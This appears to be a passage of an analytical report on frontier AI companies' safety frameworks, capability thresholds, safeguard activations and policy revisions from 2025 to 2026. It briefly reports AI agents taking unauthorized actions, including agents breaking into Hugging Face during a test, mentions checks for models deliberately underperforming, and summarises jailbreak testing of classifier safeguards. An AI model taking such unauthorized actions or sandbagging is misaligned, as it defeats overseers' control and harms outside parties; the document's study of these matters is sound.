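| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
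| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unsolved research problems were not the cause of much of the shortfall. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best commitments would give 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, such as appointing a risk officer or giving internal auditors a role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

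No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of danger not already on its list, the same gap that left the companies without a threshold for breaking encryption. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most described research directions instead of specific safeguards against losing control of an AI.

Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies had written, against a deliberately demanding standard, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how much it had reduced its risk. A company could score well on thresholds set too high to be useful, or poorly despite good unpublished practices. It could also break its commitments without losing marks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without safety documentation, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft of its framework.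 Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

The choice of what to grade also changes the ranking. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, although their written frameworks scored almost the same. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and the 2026 rewrite might score higher on outside review and lower on specifying safeguards in advance.

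### Pauses done right, or risk management done wrong?

In October 2023, within weeks of Anthropic's first such policy, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, defended these policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right* (RSP stands for "responsible scaling policy"). He argued that a good proposal for a pause has to include realistic conditions for ending it. A company with such a policy stops at a stated capability and resumes when it can show that its safeguards are adequate. He also thought that companies would more readily accept a conditional pause in the future than an immediate one, and that governments could build on their commitments.

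Siméon Campos of SaferAI took the opposite view later that month in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In established risk management, a company decides how much risk is acceptable, looks systematically for what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and severe each problem would be. Campos objected that Anthropic had skipped much of this and used thresholds too vague to constrain the company. He also thought the word "responsible" misleadingly suggested safety.

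Anthropic's policy has moved away from what Hubinger praised. The 2023 version would have stopped training whenever the required security was missing, whatever competitors did, while the 2026 version requires a delay only in two situations. His description now fits OpenAI's framework better, at least on paper, because OpenAI cannot sell a High model until its safeguards are adequate. The description fits less well at the Critical level, because OpenAI had not said in advance what would allow work to resume.

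In other ways Anthropic has moved towards what Campos wanted. It now publishes regular assessments of the overall risk from its models, explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and has a procedure for outside review. His central objection still stands, because Anthropic has not stated a maximum risk that it will accept. The low scores on this point in the 2025 study are not independent support for him, since he co-wrote it and its criteria came from a framework he had led, but readers can check the omission in the policies themselves. When a company's risk report concludes that the risk is "low", outsiders have no stated limit to compare it with, such as one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe each year.

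## What happened when models approached the thresholds?

Before 2025, the leading companies could defend a release by showing that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous. Over the next year and a half, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had models whose test results no longer supported that argument. They switched on safeguards they had already built, usually because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold and seldom because they had concluded that it clearly had.

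### Gemini 2.5 Pro and a missing report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published the safety report that should have accompanied the model. Critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

The missing report mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach one of Google's alert thresholds, the one for help with serious cyberattacks. Alert thresholds are early warnings set below Google's critical levels. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August, records that Google had deployed safeguards in response and was testing more often. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level. At launch, outsiders had no published results to compare with that finding.

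### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

The threshold that led to Anthropic's ASL-3 protections covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early in 2025, was below this threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to launch its next top model with ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready early and start finding their faults.

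The May 2025 results for Claude Opus 4 were mixed. In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times, but every participant still made critical mistakes.

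Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times would add significant risk. Opus 4 was narrowly within the acceptable range. However, each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, and if the control group's true average had been 20%, the same score with Opus 4 would have given an uplift of 3.15 times. The test also could not have shown an uplift of five times, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced an uplift of only four times.

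| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1, done with software tools | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the limit, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been |
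| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

These figures could support either conclusion. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made errors in others that would have defeated many real attackers. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it activated ASL-3. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched at the same time, was below the threshold, with an uplift of 1.7 times. The trial had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

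The safeguards were running when Opus 4 went on sale. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections on many questions. Anthropic used the layers of classifiers and monitoring that it had planned in 2024, and paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold was broader. Anthropic exempted some vetted users from the classifiers.

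To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access, and another limited how quickly data could leave the company's secure systems. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were ten gigabytes an hour, for example, a thief would need more than eight days to copy them, giving staff time to notice. Anthropic described its transfer limits as preliminary. The security standard was meant to stop attackers without state backing, and Anthropic had amended it on 14 May so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

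These controls protected copies of Opus 4 inside the company from theft, but did not address what the model might do there on its own initiative. Anthropic (2025) examined the model's potential for sabotage in a pilot report, published with a review by METR. The company completed the report in October, five months after the release. Its policy did not yet require one, because it had found that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold for automated AI research. The model had passed one early-warning programming test, but every Anthropic researcher surveyed agreed that it could not do the work of a junior colleague.

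### ChatGPT agent and the High level in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. It was the first system that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, so later improvements that might each look minor could together have taken the system across it. Judging the improvements together is a sensible way to deal with a gradual rise in risk.

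The test results were again ambiguous. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology problems, and it scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory instructions. But it correctly answered four of ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Specialists who tried it thought it could do days of research in minutes. They also found errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

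While SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that set the ten questions, was running two of its other tests, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches. Its scores fell below o3's. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the system could do when working normally.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and checked all customer traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether it was dangerous. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with weapons. It relied on internal access controls and monitoring to prevent theft of the model, including a version trained without refusals.

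*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, pointed out that OpenAI was for the first time arguing that a system was safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. This made the quality of the safeguards more important. The model responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts written by biologists. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related material, and the reasoning model caught 84% of a deliberately hard set of dangerous examples.

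If each layer failed independently at these rates, about 2.4% of difficult requests would get through all three. Someone who made 30 such requests would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one through. A good jailbreak might defeat several layers at once, which would let more requests through. But OpenAI expected a real attacker to need help over weeks or months, which would give the company many chances to notice and ban the account. When OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its own testers, its staff banned all of the testers.

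Outside testers found more serious weaknesses in ChatGPT agent before its launch. Britain's AISI discovered seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, with information that an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI fixed all seven but had not yet sent AISI the updated version for further testing when it published the system card. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways past some of its layers of safeguards. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, though it found the system more resistant than other models it had tested.

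OpenAI also measured whether novices did better on written quizzes with the agent than with a search engine. The average rose from 45% to 51% on one quiz and fell from 38% to 37% on another. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its trial and OpenAI had left them on, so OpenAI's seemingly more reassuring result could mean that the filters worked or that the model had little to add. OpenAI had also designed the study to detect only a large effect.

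The next month, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology on the same precautionary grounds.

### Google's biology alert

On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses at once. It reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is below the critical level for models that could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google was still working out whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it released the model with additional filters, monitoring and bans for abusive accounts. Google's protection against theft already met SL2 on RAND's scale, and its framework required no more than that for the critical level.

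According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), further analysis showed that Deep Think did not reach the critical level. Google had therefore kept the safeguards on for a model that turned out not to need them, which caused some extra refusals and used some extra computing power.

By the time it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, Google had revised its framework to focus on how much additional harm a model was likely to cause in the real world, rather than mainly on the model's abilities. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the biology alert that Deep Think had reached, although it scored higher than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions. Google kept its biology safeguards in place anyway. The new method may well be better. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained people some time but was of little use to others, and sometimes made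 them do worse. But a reader cannot tell how much of the change in the result came from the model and how much from the new definition.

The cybersecurity alert remained in effect. Deep Think had solved four of twelve hard hacking challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 harder challenges. It could not solve any of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a website that tracks company policies, reports the same outcome for the next version.

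Other developers published much less evidence to base such decisions on. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared seven companies that July, found no published biology or chemistry tests for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The non-profit's companion comparison, *Human uplift trials* (2025), found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial. A company that publishes no tests can avoid addressing whether its model has reached a threshold.

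### Automated research and hacking in early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For any model that crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have to write an argument explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. It determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and depended on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Because of this uncertainty, it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

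The same month, OpenAI treated a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, this was the first time the company had done so, and it again lacked definitive evidence that a model had reached the threshold. It released the model with automated monitoring and gave vetted security professionals wider access.

ChatGPT agent had been well short of this level seven months earlier. It could not complete a realistic attack on a simulated company network, even with hints, and succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution. By September 2026, OpenAI had announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company's models had gone from below High to Critical in less than the 14 months that the developer in the earlier example needed to build and activate a single safeguard.

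### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so no if-then commitment required the restriction.

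Outsiders could partly check the claimed leap in capability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. A developer that expected 14 months' notice based on the trend would have had only seven.

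A company can restrict access quickly because it does not have to build anything new. Restricting access also gives defenders time to use the model before attackers have something similar. However, most legitimate customers have to wait, and the company loses their business. The restriction also does not stop the model from causing harm inside the company or competitors from developing the same ability.

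On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's earlier policy had listed this as a measure it could take quickly if a full set of protections was not ready. Rerouting requests is less disruptive than refusing them, because a legitimate user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer. It protects against misuse only if the system recognises dangerous requests and the weaker model is not dangerous itself.

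Google also gave defenders a head start that autumn by initially limiting its new model to people working in cyber defence, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). The model had just beaten Claude Opus 5.5 on a prominent index of AI ability, so Google was holding back a very competitive product.

### Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

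In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. By September 2026, it was treating its models as past that threshold, and it placed Claude Opus 5.5 at that level in the model's system card. The next question was whether a model had reached the higher threshold, at which it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had revised the higher threshold in May to match the danger more closely.

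In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but he doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

Anthropic's earlier tests for expert-level danger somewhat support this doubt. In 2025, it tested whether Opus 4 could help experts design new weapons. In one of its tests, a single specialist talked to the model for two days and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been far below the level of concern. Anthropic also used a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, but it had no human scores for comparison and did not know what score would indicate danger. Opus 4 scored about the same as the previous model, which Anthropic treated as weak evidence of safety.

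Comparing a model with an earlier one can fail in two ways. A series of small improvements could hide the crossing of an important threshold, as Anthropic warned. If one model improves suddenly, the comparison will reveal a difference, but possibly nobody will know how dangerous the new ability is or have a safeguard ready. Mythos Preview is evidence that large jumps happen, at least in hacking. Such a jump may be less likely in biology, where a model cannot learn by trying thousands of experiments an hour, but developers shouldn't rely on that.

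### Were the safeguards ready on time?

Every model in the table below had at least some relevant safeguards running on the day of release, except possibly Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had deployed safeguards for it by August 2025, but it is unclear whether they were running at the March launch. The table leaves out gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI handled the same way as ChatGPT agent, and later models for which a company reused existing protections.

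| Model | Release | Company's finding | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Cyber alert reached, critical level not reached | Unclear; Google reported safeguards in August |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out the threshold for known weapons | Biology filters and stronger security |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High in biology | Two-stage checks on all traffic, and bans |
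| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Biology alert reached, critical level undecided | Filters, monitoring and bans |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Monitoring, with wider access for vetted users |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Leap in hacking, with no formal threshold | Access for selected organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Same class as Mythos Preview | Some requests sent to a weaker model |

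This is a good record overall, and the companies achieved it by starting early. Anthropic was building its filters by October 2024, and OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year before it released ChatGPT agent. Both began before a test had shown danger. Because the safeguards were finished, the companies could easily treat an ambiguous result as a positive one. That would have been much harder if it had meant a nine-month delay.

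The record is also partly circular, because the companies decided for themselves when a model might have reached a threshold. A company with no filter ready would have had a strong reason to decide that its model had not. The Opus 4 decision is some evidence that companies didn't act this way, since Anthropic activated its safeguards even though the uplift was within its own acceptable range. But Anthropic had already built those safeguards, so it didn't have the same reason to avoid finding that a threshold might have been reached.

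Safeguards were much less reliable before release. The companies protected the weights against theft, but they attached most of the filters to their products, and testers routinely worked with versions that had no filters or refusal training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran without its usual protections. OpenAI was still defining stronger security requirements for its research shortly before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development.

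In tests of the safeguards, skilled attackers consistently found ways through, the companies fixed the ones they knew about, and the next round of attacks took more effort. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak. The test results show that the filters make misuse slower and more difficult, but not how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expected people to find more.

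### What could outsiders check?

Outsiders could usually see which threshold a company had considered, what it had decided and many of the scores, but much less of the reasoning that connected the scores to the decision. Anthropic withheld some biology thresholds and results from the public but gave its complete assessment to the organisations that tested the model before release. Google kept its biological attack scenarios secret and relied on an internal argument that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of a longer safeguards report that its own advisory group had reviewed.

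Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of which steps a model can help with would be useful to an attacker. But it also prevents readers from judging the most important inference, from test results to real-world risk. Soon after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the companies' tests effectively measured a model's ability to help amateurs. Anthropic had conceded in its system card that it was not sure how uplift in a written test would translate into the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which it did not publish with the results.

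Government and specialist testers could check more, particularly the strength of the filters. AISI found jailbreaks that OpenAI had missed, and SecureBio identified abilities that o3 lacked. But the companies arranged the versions, questions and schedules for these tests, and the testers sometimes worked with a prototype. Google's outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and the public had to rely on Google's assurance that the final version was not materially more capable.

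The companies' reports have since become broader. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing, whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed, and measures to monitor and restrain the model itself. These sections address weaknesses in the evidence from 2025, but they don't give outsiders a way to check a model that a company is using internally and has not yet announced.

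## Do developers keep the promise when it becomes costly?

When models approached the thresholds in 2025 and early 2026, the leading companies had already built most of the safeguards they needed, so keeping their promises did not require a long pause. A promise is harder to keep when the safeguard is not ready, because the developer then has to stop work just as its new model becomes most valuable. The developer itself also decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and it can usually rewrite the rule.

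Suppose a company promises to pause if its security is ever inadequate for its next model. It sees a 10% chance of having to pause, which would cost $600 million, so the promise's expected cost is $60 million. The promise also attracts recruits and reassures governments, which is worth $100 million to the company. Three years later, the company's security is inadequate for its next model. Pausing will now cost the full $600 million, and the company has already received most of the promise's benefits. If breaking the promise would cost $200 million in lost trust, the company would save $400 million by breaking it.

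Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one available when someone makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Developers can break the promise without having been dishonest, since executives who meant it in the first year may sincerely conclude in the third that it was a mistake.

A company can also avoid the pause without openly breaking its promise. It can conclude that the model is just below the threshold, redefine the threshold, or weaken the safeguard it promised. Relaxing a rule is sometimes justified. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after infectious disease experts explained how unlikely an epidemic was. To judge a change, it helps to know whether the developer had learned something new about the danger or had only found the rule burdensome.

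### Changes close to a deadline

Anthropic's record is unusually easy to check, because the company publishes its old policies and a log of changes. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The old standard excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded every insider whom a state had compromised, and sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

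Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This argument concerns the danger and not just the cost, but it is incomplete because a single thief could publish the weights, giving an unguarded model to everyone who downloaded them. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not said what share of its staff the exclusion covered. If the company could not have met the old wording, keeping its promise would have meant holding back Claude Opus 4.

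In an earlier change, in October 2024, Anthropic turned its autonomy threshold for ASL-3 into a checkpoint that would prompt only further testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that such abilities did not need ASL-3. The same revision also made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, whereas before it only had to run tests chosen in advance.

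The timing was more awkward in February 2026. On the 10th, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of research. The new policy still required much of the same analysis, in regular reports on sabotage and similar risks, but it no longer required Anthropic to show that the risk was acceptable.

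Version 3.0 also removed the policy's references to cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation in the new text. Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, a danger the policy had recently stopped mentioning.

In July 2026, Anthropic changed its research threshold to exclude steady progress. In November it still reported the unwelcome result that it had met its threshold for faster AI research, which suggests the change was not another attempt to put the threshold out of reach. Under the new policy, however, that result no longer led automatically to a pause.

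### What replaced the commitment to pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping its broad commitment to pause in version 3.0:

- Its models had entered the zone of ambiguity, so it could not make a strong case to the public that they were dangerous.
- Governments had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the US.
- Some safeguards at the higher levels, such as RAND's SL5, might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

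Anthropic could have kept the commitment by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was certain to comply. It decided against this because doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy. That was more honest than gradually weakening the commitment. But its three reasons for not keeping the commitment concern the difficulty of proving the danger and the disadvantages of acting alone, and none is that the danger turned out to be smaller than the company had thought in 2023.

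Anthropic also argued that if a careful company paused, careless ones would set the pace. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument depends on how strongly the other companies react. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 2%. The pause increases the risk only if it raises the chance for each of the others above 1.5%, for example because they speed up or lose access to the first company's safety research. That could happen, especially over several years, but the existence of careless competitors doesn't show that it would.

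The main differences between the old policy and the current one are as follows.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | No training or deployment of the dangerous model | Delay in two situations, otherwise a judgement |
| Careless competitors | A possible reason to lower the safeguards | The starting assumption |
| Protection against state hackers | Implied at higher levels, never fully defined | Recommended to the whole industry |
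| Plans for new safeguards | Required before a model crosses a threshold | A public roadmap of goals, some with dates |
| Reporting | A report on each major model's abilities and safeguards | Regular reports on the overall risk, including from some internal models |
| Outside review | Expert advice | Public review of some reports |

The roadmap is supposed to keep up the pressure that the threat of a pause once created. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had seen that pressure work with the ASL-3 filters, which required help from many teams with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the old policy. He thinks a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Staff could see how to build the filters, but he saw no way to stop state hackers within about two years except by pausing, possibly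 for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals, including one for an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. However, a company that chooses goals it expects to reach will usually reach them. Anthropic's success is evidence of steady work, but it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a large loss to prevent a catastrophe.

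Employees are one check on the risk reports, because those who see the unredacted version can object if the public one is misleading. At first, the company promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, it has promised to show it to at least 200 people, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

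### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum used by many AI safety researchers, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". In the *Odyssey*, the crew ties Odysseus to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens, with orders to ignore him if he begs to be untied. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its policy, because its own board could change the terms and nobody outside the company could insist on the original ones.

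In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sets out the evidence for Habryka's account. Some employees told Habryka they were aiming to withstand state hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had called such policies "pauses done right", publicly told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and suggested the critic had not read the policy. After version 3.0, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy specified where the lines were, not that they would never move.

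Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He argues that these policies were mainly intended to make companies work faster on safeguards, test rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks, rather than to produce a voluntary pause. He does wish the first version had given less of an impression that Anthropic would pause alone. Karnofsky now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a stake in the outcome, but he held at least part of this view before he joined. His Carnegie primer had suggested that a company could include an escape clause in case a less careful rival came close to building a more capable model.

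Both accounts can be true. The policy always allowed for revision, but its text and some of the staff who promoted it gave people good reason to expect a pause. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, because it was unworkable and the company should never have published it. But he argues that Anthropic benefited from the promise, for instance when employees used it to justify working there, and should be held responsible for breaking it.

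Mowshowitz similarly credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of rewriting the policy just before a risky release, but thinks its new statements now deserve less trust. He also recalls that Anthropic went on to advance the frontier of AI capabilities after people had understood it to be promising not to. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would eventually force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 traders put the chance near zero.

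GovAI's analysts were more favourable, although their first reaction had been negative. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use its escape clause when the time came, or drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive response. But they also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and that Anthropic would still be assessing itself. They suggested modest promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

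I find no way around one objection to the preferred option.

 Dropping the commitment removes the reason to hide a crossed threshold only because crossing one no longer has such expensive consequences.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Version 2.0, in October 2024, was much more permissive. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

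Under the old clause, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Under the 2026 policy, it begins with weaker ones and must delay a model in only two situations, both of which require strong evidence about its competitors. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so this evidence will often be missing. When it is, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one lets Anthropic decide. Under another clause, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it need not delay a model in the meantime.

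The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a clause closer to Anthropic's old one. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These limits are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Several companies could also each conclude that their own release adds only a little to the danger.

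Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on what other companies do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

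### The pauses of 2026

Even so, companies did slow down in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents it disclosed in July. It also briefly stopped its own tests and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Both companies were responding to incidents, not to a model reaching a capability threshold.

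The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the model's release, while Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company pushed back training by at least six weeks. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a new model and would not resume general releases until its misuse filters improved. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

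The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes give up commercial advantage for safety without being forced to. It is weaker evidence that a company would keep an expensive promise. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge in January whether it has made enough progress. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss. The company in the earlier example would have had to give up $600 million with no such reward.

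In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week pause may not qualify. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

### Retroactive commitments

One response to shifting thresholds is to judge today's models by the standards people would have set before they had so much to lose. Under a proposal for "retroactive" if-then commitments, developers would act as if they had made the promises they would have written in about 2020. They might plausibly have promised to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have now done such things, or come close, so the proposal calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are necessary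 and developers have put them in place.

The proposal guards against gradual shifts in what people find alarming. In 2020, many people would probably have thought a developer should stop if hundreds of its agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But since nobody wrote these commitments, anyone who already wants a pause can imagine a rule that today's models have broken. People in 2020 could also have been wrong about which abilities were dangerous, as Anthropic believes it was about its first autonomy threshold. A pause until safety researchers agree might also never end.

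Companies' old published policies provide a firmer standard. An outside reviewer could apply the 2023 text to each new model, list the safeguards it would have required, and ask the company to justify every departure from that list. The company could still correct mistakes, but it would be harder for it to forget what it had promised.

### Which laws require safeguards?

A law can change developers' incentives by increasing the penalties for breaking a promise or by letting someone other than the developer make the decision. Most current rules do more to make companies publish their plans than to specify what the plans must contain.

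California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds and reduces catastrophic risks, but the state does not choose the thresholds or safeguards. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which would hardly matter if doing so saved it $400 million. The law may also encourage vague promises, because the state can enforce only what the company has written. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so its voluntary policy can include goals the company does not want to be legally bound to meet.

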